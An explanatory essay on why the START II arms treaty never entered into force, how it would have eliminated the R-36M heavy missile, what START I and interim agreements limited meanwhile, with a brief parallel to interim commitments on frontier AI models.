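# Treaties that lapse or never enter into force: START II, the R-36M missiles and interim commitments on frontier AI

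## Why can a signed treaty leave its subject unregulated?

START II was a nuclear arms treaty that the United States and Russia signed in January 1993. It would have eliminated every R-36M, a family of very large Soviet missiles that NATO calls the SS-18. Legislatures in both countries eventually approved the treaty, but it never entered into force, so it bound neither country. Many of the missiles stayed in their silos, although an older treaty, START I, limited them from December 1994.

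Any international agreement on the most capable AI systems would probably face a similar wait before entering into force, and those systems are already in use. Missiles and AI models are very different, but the legal problem is similar and starts with the legal effect of a signature.

### From signature to entry into force

Once negotiators settle a treaty's text, representatives of each state sign it. The glossary of treaty terms from WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, distinguishes two kinds of signature. A "definitive" signature binds the state at once, and governments use it mostly for routine business between two countries. A signature "subject to ratification" confirms the agreed text and shows that the state is willing to continue the process, but does not bind the state to the treaty. It does create a much more limited duty to refrain in good faith from acts that would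 defeat the treaty's object and purpose. States normally sign major arms treaties subject to ratification.

Ratification is the formal consent that binds a state to a treaty, and it usually comes after the legislature has approved. The delay after signing is deliberate. According to the WIPO glossary, ratification gives a state time to seek approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires. Most constitutions do not let a government bind the country by signature alone on serious matters.

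Each state must then convey its consent to the others through an instrument of ratification, a signed and sealed document. Two states exchange these documents directly. When there are many parties, each state deposits its own with a depositary, often the United Nations. The treaty enters into force when the conditions it sets are met. For two states, this is commonly the exchange itself, and for many states, a set number of ratifications, sometimes including those of particular countries. Until then, the treaty's main duties bind no one unless the signatories have agreed to apply some of them provisionally.

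The ratification gap, the time between a treaty's signature and its entry into force, can be long even when nobody opposes the treaty. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets out most of the rules just described, took from May 1969 until January 1980 to enter into force.

START I took more than three years to enter into force, according to the dates in *Nuclear Arms Control* (Woolf, 2006), a briefing for the US Congress. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in July 1991. The Soviet Union dissolved within five months, leaving its strategic weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. In May 1992 those four countries signed a protocol with the United States that made them all parties to the treaty. The US Senate gave its consent that October. The Russian parliament approved the treaty in November, but declared that Russia would not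 exchange instruments of ratification until the other three republics had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons. Ukraine delayed joining for nearly two years, until it had obtained compensation and security assurances. START I entered into force on December 5, 1994, so neither it nor START II was in force during the first 23 months after START II was signed.

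Treaties also end. A party may withdraw, normally after a notice period set by the treaty. The United States announced in December 2001 that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, a 1972 agreement limiting missile defences, and the withdrawal took effect six months later. Other treaties expire on a set date, whether or not the parties have a replacement.

### Pending, abandoned, lapsed

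"There is no treaty in force" can describe three rather different situations.

A treaty is pending when states have signed it but have not completed the remaining steps needed for it to enter into force. For example, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and has yet to enter into force. States can also reverse steps they have already taken. Russia ratified the test ban in 2000 and revoked its ratification in November 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *Arms Control and Proliferation Profile* of the country.

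A treaty is abandoned when a state whose consent it needs gives up on it before it enters into force. START II shows how hard it can be to tell an abandoned treaty from one that is only delayed. Russia gave up on it in 2002, but Woolf's summary of April 2006 still listed it as a treaty that "has not yet entered into force", which was literally true.

A treaty that enters into force can still lapse, leaving its subject unregulated if no successor is in force. New START, which capped American and Russian strategic nuclear forces from 2011, expired this way on February 5, 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that Russia had offered to keep observing the central limits informally, but the United States did not respond. The expiry left no legally binding limit on the two countries' deployed strategic weapons.

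These differences matter to anyone trying to fill the gap. A treaty lapses on a date governments know years ahead, and the parties can choose to keep its inspectors, databases and habits of compliance. A pending treaty may have none of these yet, but its signatories have said they intend to join, which is some basis for asking them to show restraint in the meantime. Abandonment removes that basis and may happen without warning.

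In all three situations, the subject goes unregulated only if nothing else covers it. An earlier treaty or a domestic law may still apply, or both governments may keep a promise that has no legal force. When someone cites a failed treaty, it is therefore worth checking what else was in force at the time.

### Who has to say yes

In the United States the president makes treaties but needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present. If all 100 vote, 34 can block a treaty. The president ratifies treaties, although people often mistakenly say the Senate does. In the interview *Arthur J. Rynearson on the Senate in the Treaty-Making Process*, Rynearson, a lawyer who drafted treaty conditions for senators, describes the Senate's vote as necessary but not sufficient, because the president may decline to ratify even after the Senate has agreed. The president also decides which international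 agreements to submit as treaties, though senators can apply pressure. Rynearson recalled a committee chairman who threatened to stall diplomatic appointments until the president submitted a particular agreement.

A treaty can sit in the Senate for a very long time because, unlike a bill, it does not expire at the end of each two-year Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026). It goes back to the Foreign Relations Committee, which is free to do nothing. Postponing a treaty indefinitely would dispose of it for good, but that motion needs a two-thirds vote. The Senate can also vote a treaty down or agree to return it to the president, but one with middling support can easily end up neither approved nor rejected.

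Russia approves such treaties by passing a federal law. Under the constitution, in the English text published by the Council of Europe, the lower house, the State Duma, must pass the law by a majority of all its deputies, or 226 of 450. Most Russian laws can take effect without being examined by the upper house, the Federation Council, but a law ratifying a treaty is one of the few kinds it must examine. The president then signs both the law and the instrument of ratification.

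Russia's formal requirements for ratifying a treaty are easier to meet than America's, but how much they matter in practice depends on who holds power. In January 2011, while the Duma was considering New START, Reif and Estanislau (2011), in *Russia’s Process for Ratification of the New START Treaty*, expected no serious opposition because the legislature would do what President Medvedev and Prime Minister Putin wanted. The Duma that considered START II in the 1990s was far less willing to do what President Yeltsin wanted.

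Both legislatures can say "yes, if". Rynearson's explanation for the American case is simple: a body that may refuse its consent for any reason may also attach terms to it. The Senate has done so since 1795, when it accepted a commercial treaty with Britain on condition that one article on trade with the West Indies be suspended. The Congressional Research Service's *Reservations, Understandings, Declarations, and Other Conditions to Treaties* (2022) sorts the terms by what they do:

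- A reservation changes what the country is legally obliged to do. The Senate accepted a treaty restricting incendiary weapons, for instance, while reserving a right to use them where that would reduce civilian casualties.
- An understanding states how the country reads an unclear term.
- A declaration records the Senate's opinion on a matter of policy.
- Other conditions set procedural requirements, such as a report or a certification that the president must send to the Senate.

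If the Senate wants to change the treaty's actual words, the president has to reopen negotiations with the other parties.

Conditions are useful largely because they let doubtful legislators vote for a treaty, but they can also delay or block it. In a treaty between two states, each side must find the other's act of ratification consistent with its own before they exchange instruments, so terms written to satisfy one legislature must also be considered by the other. Reif and Estanislau describe how this happened with New START. Moscow had decided to move in step with Washington because it feared ratifying first and then seeing the Senate reject the treaty. Two Duma committees recommended approval in July 2010. The Senate committee then attached 26 conditions, understandings and declarations, the full Senate kept delaying, and the Duma committees withdrew their recommendation. After the Senate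 approved the treaty on December 22, the Duma gave preliminary approval within two days, by 350 votes to 58, and then added six articles of its own interpretation. None of this changed the text of the treaty, which entered into force in February 2011, ten months after signature, a short time for an arms control treaty.

A legislature can also make its approval of a treaty conditional on outside events, as the Russian parliament did when it made START I's entry into force depend on action by Ukraine. Ukraine acted about two years later. If the event never happens, the condition has the same effect as rejecting the treaty, even if the legislature voted to approve it.

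### The missile

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a land-based missile with a range of more than 5,500 kilometres. Its rocket motors burn for the first few minutes, and the payload then coasts through space and falls towards its target. Many ICBMs stand in silos, hardened shafts in the ground that protect them well against a near miss. But a silo cannot move, and the other side knows where it is.

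Early ICBMs carried one warhead each. A MIRV (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle) is a payload of several warheads that can each be aimed at a different target. After the main rocket burns out, a small powered platform called a bus steers onto one path, releases a warhead, then shifts to another path and releases the next. The United States put the first such missile, the three-warhead Minuteman III, into service in 1970, largely because several warheads per missile could overwhelm any Soviet defence. The Soviet Union followed in the mid-1970s, and later versions of the R-36M carried ten warheads.

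START I classed an ICBM as heavy if it weighed more than 106 tonnes at launch or had a throw-weight of more than 4.35 tonnes. Throw-weight is roughly the mass that a missile can deliver towards its targets. The R-36M weighs about twice the launch-weight threshold and was the only heavy ICBM that either side had deployed.

Ten warheads in one silo worried people more than ten warheads in ten silos because of the exchange ratio, the number of warheads an attacker destroys for each one it uses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two countries each have 100 silo missiles carrying ten warheads apiece, and that a warhead aimed at a silo has an 80% chance of destroying it. If one country strikes first and aims two warheads at each of the other's silos, it uses 200 warheads, or 20 missiles. Each silo has a 4% chance (0.2 × 0.2) of surviving both shots, so on average the victim is left with four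 missiles and 40 warheads. The attacker still has 80 missiles and 800 warheads.

If every missile carries a single warhead, an attacker that fires all 100 of its missiles, one at each silo, destroys about 80. The victim then has 20 missiles left and the attacker has none, so striking first puts the attacker at a disadvantage.

When each missile carries ten warheads, both governments can make this calculation, and each knows that the other can. In a crisis, waiting looks dangerous even to a side that does not want to attack. A government could launch as soon as radar or satellites report incoming missiles, before they land, but its leaders would then have only minutes to decide whether the report is true. Heavy missiles made the problem worse because the R-36M threatened American silos and was itself the most rewarding target in Russia. This reasoning led to START II's ban on land-based missiles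 with more than one warhead.

The calculation leaves out submarines at sea, which would survive an attack on silos and could retaliate, so even a perfect first strike would risk devastating retaliation. It also assumes the attack would work, but nobody has ever tested an attack on hundreds of silos at once, and the first warhead to explode might destroy the second on its way in. These are good reasons to doubt that either government would have tried a first strike, but they do less to remove the pressure to launch on warning, especially for the Soviet Union and then Russia, which kept a much larger share of its warheads on land-based missiles than the United States did.

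### The models

An AI model is stored as a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer sets by training the model on data. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability of its time, so today's frontier model will lose the label as better ones appear, even though its own capability stays the same. A deployed model is one already in use, whether the developer offers it as an online service, uses it inside the company or releases it for download. If anyone can download the weights, it is an open-weight model. A developer can switch off or alter a service that it runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall copies of the weights that other people have saved.

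An agreement on future limits, whether for missiles or AI models, tends to leave open what should apply to systems already in use until it takes effect. Negotiators argue about what the final rules should be, but those rules may take three years to bind anyone, or ten, or may never do so.

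## What did START II require of the R-36M, and why did it never enter into force?

START II would have eliminated the R-36M in two steps. Article I, reproduced in the research group NTI's *START II Treaty*, would have limited each side to 650 warheads on deployed heavy ICBMs after a first phase and none after January 1, 2003. START I counted ten warheads on each R-36M, the only heavy ICBM deployed, so the first limit would have allowed 65 missiles.

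### What Russia would have had to destroy

The Soviet Union had 308 silos for the R-36M when it signed START I, which required the destruction of half of them. START II covered the remaining 154. Russia could convert up to 90 of these to hold a smaller missile with one warhead, and had to destroy the rest, at least 64. The *START II Article-by-Article Analysis* (1993), a US government commentary written for the Senate and available from the Federation of American Scientists, explains the procedures clause by clause.

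To convert a silo, Russian crews would remove the missile, pour five metres of concrete into the bottom, and fix a ring no more than 2.9 metres across into the upper part. The silo would then be too short and too narrow for an R-36M. The crews would have to attach the ring so that nobody could take it out intact. American inspectors could watch the whole pour, or measure the depth of the silo before and after it. They could also make four extra inspections a year at the converted silos once new missiles were in place.

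START II also required Russia to destroy every R-36M missile, including those in storage, along with its launch canister, the tube that holds the missile in its silo. START I had mostly limited launchers, meaning silos, submarine tubes and bombers, and a country that destroyed a launcher could usually keep the missile. Under START II, workers would remove the warheads, drain the fuel, cut each stage and engine nozzle in two, and cut up and crush the bus that releases the warheads. Inspectors had to be present because satellites could not show whether the objects being cut up were real missiles. Russia could instead dispose of an R-36M by launching it into space. It could not keep one by removing nine of its ten warheads, because the treaty ruled out that option for heavy missiles.

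About a third of the missiles, 104 of the 308, were in Kazakhstan, which was not a party to START II. Russia's foreign minister promised in a letter to seek an agreement on moving them to Russia for destruction. The US secretary of state replied that the United States was going ahead on the understanding that this would happen.

### Why Russia agreed

The 154 remaining missiles that Russia was giving up could carry 1,540 warheads, more than half of the roughly 2,800 that analysts expected it to keep on land-based missiles under START I. That estimate comes from the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *START II Treaty* (1995). According to the same report, the United States wanted to get rid of land-based missiles with several warheads, and Russia wanted an arsenal it could afford after the Soviet collapse.

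President George H. W. Bush proposed the ban in January 1992. Yeltsin accepted it in principle, but objected that it mainly affected land-based missiles, Russia's traditional strength, and did not reduce the American lead in submarines and bombers. Bush then agreed to deeper cuts in submarine warheads. In the last weeks of 1992, the United States also agreed that Russia could convert the 90 silos and keep 105 of its SS-19s, a smaller missile, if it reduced the load on each from six warheads to one. In return, Russia agreed to destroy all its R-36Ms.

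START II left a disagreement over missile defence unresolved. Bush and Yeltsin agreed on the treaty's outline in June 1992 and, on the same day, issued a statement endorsing cooperation on missile defence. The treaty's preamble cites that statement in the same sentence as the ABM Treaty, which tightly restricted missile defences. The negotiators left open how the two fitted together, and within a few years the Senate was relying on the statement and the Duma on the ABM Treaty.

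### Deadlines that did not wait

The first phase was to end seven years after START I entered into force. Because START I entered into force later than expected, that deadline moved to December 5, 2001. The final deadline stayed fixed at January 1, 2003, which left less than 13 months between the two.

The schedule required an oddly uneven pace. Going from 308 silos to 65 in seven years meant eliminating or converting about 35 a year, the figure the US government gave the Senate. Dealing with the last 65 in under 13 months meant a rate of about 60 a year. If the two countries had agreed on a programme of assistance within a year of the treaty's entry into force, the final deadline would have moved up to the end of 2000.

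Neither deadline depended on when START II itself entered into force. The governments had expected it to enter into force in 1993, and every month the legislatures took after that left one month less for destroying missiles.

### The Senate approves

Bush sent the treaty to the Senate in January 1993, days before leaving office. START II could not enter into force before START I, which did so in December 1994, so an earlier vote would have had no practical effect. The Foreign Relations Committee recommended approval in December 1995, and the full Senate approved the treaty on January 26, 1996. The roll call in the Congressional Record (1996) lists 87 senators in favour and four against; the count of 84 to 7 that sometimes appears is wrong. One of the four was Jesse Helms, the North Carolina Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee.

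The Senate attached conditions and declarations to START II, which are reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *START II Treaty* (1996). Under one condition, ratifying START II did not oblige the United States to accept any modification or extension of the ABM Treaty. In one declaration, the senators asked that any later agreement changing START II, including its timetable, be submitted to the Senate for approval. In another, they called defences against ballistic missiles "essential". They thought deterrence based only on the threat of retaliation suited the old hostile relationship with Moscow, not the new one, and might not work against other countries that were acquiring missiles. Their committee had gone further and called a national missile defence "imperative". It also complained that the Clinton administration had dropped talks with Russia on building defences together.

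None of this prevented Clinton from ratifying the treaty. But the Senate had put in writing that it wanted missile defences and expected to vote on any new timetable, and both issues soon became obstacles to the treaty.

### What the Duma objected to

Yeltsin did not submit the treaty to the Duma until 1995, and the deputies then held hearings for two years without voting on it. The Congressional Research Service's *START II Debate in the Russian Duma*, updated in April 2000, sets out their objections in detail.

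Many objections to the treaty concerned money. START II would have removed the core of the Russian arsenal, and Russia could not afford to replace it. As other weapons also wore out, its forces might fall to about 1,500 warheads by 2010, less than half of what the treaty allowed. Lev Rokhlin, who chaired the Duma's defence committee, estimated that returning to the limit would take 500 to 700 new single-warhead missiles and cost $40 billion to $50 billion. The treaty would still have let American submarines carry missiles with several warheads each.

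Deputies also complained that the United States could reverse its cuts more easily. It would meet the limits largely by removing warheads from missiles and keeping the missiles, whereas Russia would have to cut up its R-36Ms. Two Russian critics, Alexei Podberezkin and Anton Surikov, claimed that this would leave about 2,000 American warheads in storage that could be put back on the missiles. Estimates in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee report support that figure. The United States expected to keep 336 Trident submarine missiles with five warheads each instead of eight, and 500 Minuteman IIIs with one instead of three, which would remove 2,008 warheads. Russia could put 525 warheads back on its 105 SS-19s.

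Missile defence made the loss of the R-36M look worse, because a missile with many warheads is a cheap way to overwhelm defences. Yuriy Maslyukov, a Communist and former deputy, warned that Russia might have as few as 300 warheads by 2010, and that even a limited American system could then cast doubt on Russia's ability to retaliate. These forecasts were rough, and other critics used a figure five times as high. Few deputies believed that the United States would stop at a small system meant to counter minor nuclear powers.

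NATO was also taking in new members in Central and Eastern Europe. Deputies feared that short-range nuclear weapons based there could reach targets deep inside Russia, whose conventional forces were too weak to offset the threat. American officials saw no connection between NATO's plans and START II, and most thought the Duma had linked the two to gain leverage.

The Russian government answered that the country's forces would shrink with or without a treaty, and START II would at least make the Americans shrink theirs. Igor Sergeyev, the defence minister, had some influence in this debate because he had commanded the missile forces. The committee estimated that with only START I in force, the United States would have about 9,400 strategic weapons and Russia about 6,800. Under START II, the totals would be about 3,400 and 3,300, if Russia could pay for its share.

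The critics were right that START II favoured the United States, but rejecting it would not have given Russia parity. Opponents wanted to keep the R-36M in service for longer and eventually build a new heavy missile, which would have required a new factory because the old one was in Ukraine. Many supporters agreed that the treaty was unequal and hoped to correct it through a third treaty, START III, with lower limits. Opponents replied that once the United States had START II, it would have little reason to negotiate another treaty.

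### More time, and another vote

Clinton and Yeltsin tried to meet these objections in Helsinki in March 1997. They agreed to begin negotiating START III, with a limit of 2,000 to 2,500 warheads, as soon as START II entered into force. They also agreed to give Russia more time. Their foreign ministers wrote the new dates into a protocol, usually called the Extension Protocol, which they signed in New York on September 26, 1997. A summary from the Federation of American Scientists gives both changes:

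| Limit on heavy-missile warheads | Date under the 1993 text | Date under the 1997 Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| 650 | December 5, 2001 | December 31, 2004 |
| 0 | January 1, 2003 | December 31, 2007 |

Russian officials told the Duma that the extra years would save money, because the missiles would reach the end of their service lives by 2007 and START II would then add nothing to the cost of getting rid of them. To reassure Washington about the delay, both governments pledged to deactivate the weapons by the end of 2003.

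Article VII of START II required any amendment to go through the same ratification procedure as the treaty. The Senate had approved the treaty with the old dates, but the Duma was now considering it with new ones. Clinton decided to wait for the Duma to act before asking the Senate to vote again.

On the same day in New York, ministers signed several agreements about the ABM Treaty. One named Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine as the Soviet Union's successors under the treaty. Two others tried to distinguish defences against long-range missiles, which the treaty limited, from defences against shorter-range ones, which it did not. These agreements did not affect how many R-36Ms Russia could keep. Clinton withheld them from the Senate as well.

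### Two and a half years of postponements

Yeltsin resubmitted START II, with the Protocol, in April 1998. That month he also forced the Duma to accept his choice of prime minister, Sergei Kiriyenko, and many deputies retaliated by refusing to take up his other priorities. Deputies also had little interest in the treaty itself. Fewer than 50 came to the General Staff's meetings on it in June, though the organisers had expected more than 150.

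By the end of November the Duma had a draft ratification law, but the Communists held up the debate because there was no draft law to finance the nuclear forces. In mid-December the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and the Duma put the treaty off again. Washington then announced that it would seek changes to the ABM Treaty to allow a missile defence site in Alaska. The Duma had rescheduled the debate for April 2, 1999, but cancelled it when NATO began bombing Yugoslavia.

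A change of politicians broke the deadlock. Elections in December 1999 weakened the Communists, and Yeltsin resigned on December 31. Deputies could no longer hurt him by blocking the treaty, and his successor, Vladimir Putin, wanted it approved. On April 14, 2000, the Duma voted for it by 288 to 131, a wider margin than expected. The vote followed what the Los Angeles Times' *Russians Ratify Arms Control Pact* (2000) described as a last-minute appeal from Putin. The Federation Council then approved the treaty by 122 to 15, and Putin signed the law on May 4.

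The treaty was still not in force after the Duma's vote. Clinton (2000), in *Statement on Russian State Duma Action on the START II Treaty*, called the vote "a critical step" towards entry into force. The United States had to take all the remaining steps, including those the Duma had added.

### The Duma's condition and the Senate's answer

The Russian law, in the translation in the Federation of American Scientists' *START II* (2000), tied START II to the ABM Treaty in two ways. Article 2 listed events that would entitle Russia to withdraw from START II once it was in force, including American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty and the deployment of nuclear weapons in new NATO countries. Article 9 kept START II from entering into force by barring Russia from exchanging instruments of ratification until the United States had ratified the Extension Protocol and the 1997 agreements on the ABM Treaty.

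Helms had already indicated that the Senate would reject the ABM agreements. Helms and many other conservative Republicans thought the ABM Treaty wrongly held back American missile defences, according to *Russia Ratifies START II, Extension Protocol; ABM-Related Agreements Also Approved* (Bleek, 2000). They also believed the treaty was no longer in effect, because the Senate had never approved any successors to the Soviet Union as parties. In their view, approving the agreement on successors would have revived a treaty they wanted to be rid of.

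On April 26, less than two weeks after the Duma's vote, Helms announced that his committee would not consider any arms control agreement with Russia before the November elections, as the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, reported. He feared Clinton would settle for small changes to the ABM Treaty to get a deal. Clinton was seeking a package that would allow a limited national defence within the ABM Treaty and make deeper cuts through START III. According to an analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2000), a Washington research institute, this had little chance because Russia would reject any terms that satisfied the Senate. The Senate never voted on the 1997 agreements.

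The next president, George W. Bush, preferred to leave the ABM Treaty altogether. He gave notice on December 13, 2001, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* records, and the withdrawal took effect on June 13, 2002. Article 9 still required the United States to ratify agreements about the ABM Treaty, which was no longer in force.

Russia's foreign ministry responded the next day with a statement that the Acronym Institute reprinted in *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II, June 13/14* (2002). The title's "withdrawal" is imprecise, because START II had never entered into force. The ministry noted "the absence of any prerequisites" for it to do so, and said Russia no longer considered itself bound even by a signatory's duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The ministry also claimed that the United States had refused to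 ratify START II. This was misleading, because the Senate had approved the original treaty in 1996 but not the 1997 package.

Boese (2002), in *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*, called the announcement more symbolic than substantive. For two years the treaty had been unlikely to take effect, and in May 2002 the U.S. and Russian presidents had signed a replacement, the Moscow Treaty, which did not ban multiple warheads.

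### Which causes mattered most

The link to the ABM Treaty was the biggest obstacle to START II. The Duma would accept START II only if the ABM Treaty survived, but the senators who controlled the next vote wanted to end it. In June 2002, a US official told reporters that Russia's conditions had "made it impossible" for START II to enter into force, which is true but leaves out the senators' opposition to the ABM Treaty.

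It is hard to see what wording could have fixed that. An explicit right to leave START II if the ABM Treaty collapsed would have added little, because Article VI already let either side withdraw over events that jeopardised its supreme interests. The Duma had written its own reading of that right into Article 2 of its law but still insisted on Article 9. This suggests that the deputies wanted influence over American missile defences more than protection from them. Boese similarly writes that many Russian politicians disliked START II but came to see it as leverage to preserve the ABM Treaty.

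The fixed deadlines were a drafting mistake. If the negotiators had counted the years from START II's entry into force, delay would not have shortened the time for destroying missiles, and the main argument for the Extension Protocol would have disappeared. The Senate's 1996 vote would then still have covered the text that the Duma approved in 2000. But a moving deadline lets a country keep its missiles longer by ratifying late. The original text gave Russia ten years from signature, and ten years from May 2000 would have run to 2010, well past the date in the Protocol. The negotiators could have limited this by capping the extension at, say, five years.

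They could also have made the timetable easier to change. START II set up a joint commission that could agree on measures to improve the treaty's "viability and effectiveness", but did not explicitly allow it to move the deadlines. If the treaty had given the commission a limited power to do so, the two governments might have extended the schedule without a new round of ratification. The Senate guarded the timetable closely and might have objected, but it would have decided the question in 1996, as part of a treaty it approved by 87 to 4, rather than in 2000, when Helms was refusing to consider anything.

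Probably neither change would have been enough in 2000, because the Duma could still have demanded ratification of the ABM agreements. Without the Protocol, however, the treaty would have needed further Senate action only if the Duma asked for it.

The crises over Iraq and Yugoslavia delayed the Duma's vote by about 16 months, until 2000, but they do not explain why the treaty failed afterwards. Even if the Duma had approved it in December 1998, the Protocol would still have needed the Senate's consent. If the Duma had insisted on the ABM agreements then, they would have faced the same opposition.

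An earlier delay did more harm. In the first half of 1996, the Senate had approved the original text, and neither the Protocol nor the 1997 ABM agreements existed yet. If the Duma had approved the treaty then without adding conditions, the two governments could have brought START II into force almost at once. Many American analysts expected the Duma to vote after Russia's presidential election that June. It did not, mainly because too few deputies supported the treaty. Better drafting would have won over only those whose main worry was the deadline.

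Finally, both governments' priorities changed. In 1992 the ban on land-based missiles with multiple warheads was a major American goal. Ten years later a State Department spokesman said George W. Bush was "not terribly concerned" about how Russia deployed its warheads. For Russia, keeping the R-36M had become the cheaper way to maintain its warhead numbers and a useful way to counter missile defences.

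This change might have undone START II even if it had entered into force. Putin told the Duma before the vote that Russia would leave the treaty if the United States abandoned the ABM Treaty. If START II had entered into force in May 2000 and Russia had left in June 2002 as Putin promised, the treaty would have lasted little more than two years, and the first deadline in the Protocol would still have been two and a half years away. Russia might have scrapped some R-36Ms sooner, but it could legally have kept many of the rest. Bush might have hesitated to leave the ABM Treaty if doing so had cost him a working ban on the R-36M, but this seems unlikely given how little the ban seemed to matter to his administration by then.

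## What limited the R-36M while START II was pending, and what limits it now?

START I limited the R-36M from December 1994 until December 2009, including most of the nine years in which START II was pending. The common summary that START II's failure left the missiles outside any regime is therefore wrong for most of those nine years. It is closer to the truth for the 23 months between START II's signature and START I's entry into force, the 14 months after START I expired, and the time since New START expired in February 2026.

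### START I's ceiling

START I, formally the *Treaty on the Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1991), set a separate limit on heavy ICBMs within its overall limits. Starting seven years after the treaty entered into force, neither side could deploy more than 154 heavy ICBMs, half the Soviet total of 308, or more than 1,540 warheads on them. START I also banned new types of heavy ICBM, heavier versions of the R-36M and mobile launchers for heavy ICBMs. Russia could therefore keep half of its R-36Ms but could not test or deploy a successor in the same class.

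The treaty required the cuts in three phases, ending three, five and seven years after it entered into force. The first two phases limited only total forces, so Moscow could have met those limits by scrapping other weapons and kept all 308 R-36Ms until the last two years.

An exchange of letters closed this gap. On July 30, 1991, the day before the signing, the head of the Soviet delegation, Yuri Nazarkin, assured his American counterpart, Linton Brooks, that the number of deployed heavy missiles and their silos would fall by at least 22 a year until it reached the ceiling. At that minimum rate, the cuts would total 154 over seven years. The silos had to be destroyed rather than converted for smaller missiles. The letters formed a binding agreement that took effect only when START I did. The U.S. State Department's collection of START documents includes them with the *Agreement on Early Exhibitions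 of Strategic Offensive Arms*.

Each side could check the other's numbers. The parties exchanged data on the types and locations of their weapons every six months, inspected each other's bases, and shared telemetry, the measurements a missile transmits during a test flight. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Final Reductions* (2001) explains that inspections continued after the parties completed the cuts in December 2001. American inspectors could visit R-36M bases for another eight years.

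### Kazakhstan's missiles and the pace of the cuts

The 104 R-36Ms in Kazakhstan were removed first. By January 1997 the country had no ICBMs left and the total number of R-36Ms had fallen from 308 to 186, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Soviet/Russian Strategic Forces* (1997). That is a drop of 122, so Russia had by then eliminated only 18 of the silos on its own territory.

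The United States helped pay for dismantling through the Nunn-Lugar programme, which Congress set up in 1991 to help the former Soviet republics secure and destroy their weapons. This money did not depend on START II. The programme was already supporting early deactivation of missiles when Clinton and Yeltsin met in Helsinki in March 1997, according to the White House's *Joint Statement on Parameters on Future Reductions in Nuclear Forces* (1997).

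Russia then slowed down, eliminating 20 more silos between January 1997 and July 2001, or fewer than five a year. Nazarkin's letter had promised at least 22 "each year", so on a strict reading Russia fell short for several years running. But the early removals from Kazakhstan had put the total well ahead of schedule. A steady 22 a year would have left 264 missiles at the end of 1996 and 176 at the end of 2000. The actual totals were about 186 in 1996 and close to 176 or lower in 2000. In December 2001 the State Department announced the "successful completion" of the reductions and did not mention the slow years.

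### Before START I was in force

No treaty in force required cuts to the R-36M until START I took effect in December 1994, but its parties were already cutting their forces. In September 1994, Clinton and Yeltsin (1994), in *Joint Statement on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Security*, welcomed the parties' "ongoing deactivation and dismantlement" of weapons. They also agreed that their defence ministers would exchange information every three months on the systems they had deactivated or destroyed.

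A few smaller agreements had already shown that some parts of arms control can start at once. When the United States and the Soviet Union signed START I on July 31, 1991, they also signed an agreement on early exhibitions, which entered into force the same day. Each side had to display the missiles and bombers that START I covered and let the other's inspectors examine them. They had 240 days to finish, until late March 1992, almost three years before START I entered into force. The host chose the locations, and each team could have up to 15 inspectors.

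The early exhibitions required much less of the two governments than START I did. Neither side had to give up a weapon, and the agreement ended as soon as the exhibitions were over. The inspectors' findings could still be used once START I was in force, so the work would not be wasted if ratification took years. A companion agreement, also in force on signature, required the two sides to exchange lists of proposed inspectors at least 30 days before START I took effect, which gave each government time to object to particular people before inspections began.

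A May 1988 agreement also required, and still requires, each country to give the other at least 24 hours' notice before launching an ICBM or a submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the planned launch area and area of impact. The agreement covers R-36M tests but does not limit how many missiles a country may have.

### The one START II rule that applied from signature

Only one measure in START II took effect before ratification. Article II banned each side from transferring heavy ICBMs to anyone, and Article VI, in the text NTI reproduces, applied that ban provisionally from the date of signature.

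The ban closed a small gap in START I, which allowed transfers among its parties. Kazakhstan had silos built for the R-36M, so without the ban Russia could legally have supplied it with more missiles. The US government's commentary for the Senate, published by the Federation of American Scientists, called the ban a "useful collateral constraint" and noted that it didn't affect the United States, which had no heavy ICBMs.

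The transfer ban also required little of Russia, since Moscow was trying to bring the missiles in Kazakhstan back for destruction. The ban made it harder for heavy missiles to spread to other countries while START II was pending. The provisions for reducing the number in Russia, taking missiles off alert and letting American inspectors watch their destruction all had to wait for entry into force. The ban presumably ended when Russia gave up on the treaty in June 2002.

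### The promises to deactivate early

Clinton and Yeltsin twice promised to disable the missiles that START II would eliminate, well before the missiles were destroyed. Neither promise served as an interim measure, because neither required anything while START II was pending.

The presidents announced the first promise in Washington on September 28, 1994. In *The President's News Conference With President Boris Yeltsin of Russia*, Clinton (1994) said both countries would start removing warheads as soon as START I took effect and both had ratified START II, instead of taking the nine years that START II allowed. Yeltsin said the plan would save at least seven years. The joint statement issued the next day also said deactivation would follow "once the START II Treaty is ratified", so the promise to act quickly applied only after the legislatures had finished, however long that took.

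The presidents made the second promise in Helsinki in March 1997. To make up for START II's later deadlines, they agreed that both countries would deactivate the weapons by the end of 2003. But their joint statement listed this as a component of START III, which they would begin to negotiate only once START II was in force.

Six months later the foreign ministers put the promise into an exchange of letters. Primakov (1997), in *Primakov Letter on Early Deactivation*, proposed that "upon entry into force of the Treaty" (START II), both countries would deactivate the weapons by December 31, 2003, by removing their warheads or taking other agreed steps. Albright (1997), in *Albright Letter on Early Deactivation*, accepted in the same words. Experts would also begin working out deactivation methods and a programme of American aid for deactivation only after START II entered into force.

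The letters had a second condition with the same effect. The agreement they formed would enter into force on the day START II did, and would last only as long as START II. In an April 1998 report to Congress, *Clinton Report on US-Russia Helsinki Joint Statement*, Clinton (1998) called the letters "legally binding", though the duty the two governments had agreed on would become binding only later. Clinton still planned to ask for the Senate's consent to it.

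The condition became stricter between 1994, when it required only that both countries ratify the treaty, and 1997, when it required the treaty to be in force. The difference mattered in 2000, once both legislatures had approved START II. Someone could then have argued that the 1994 condition was nearly met, but the 1997 condition plainly was not.

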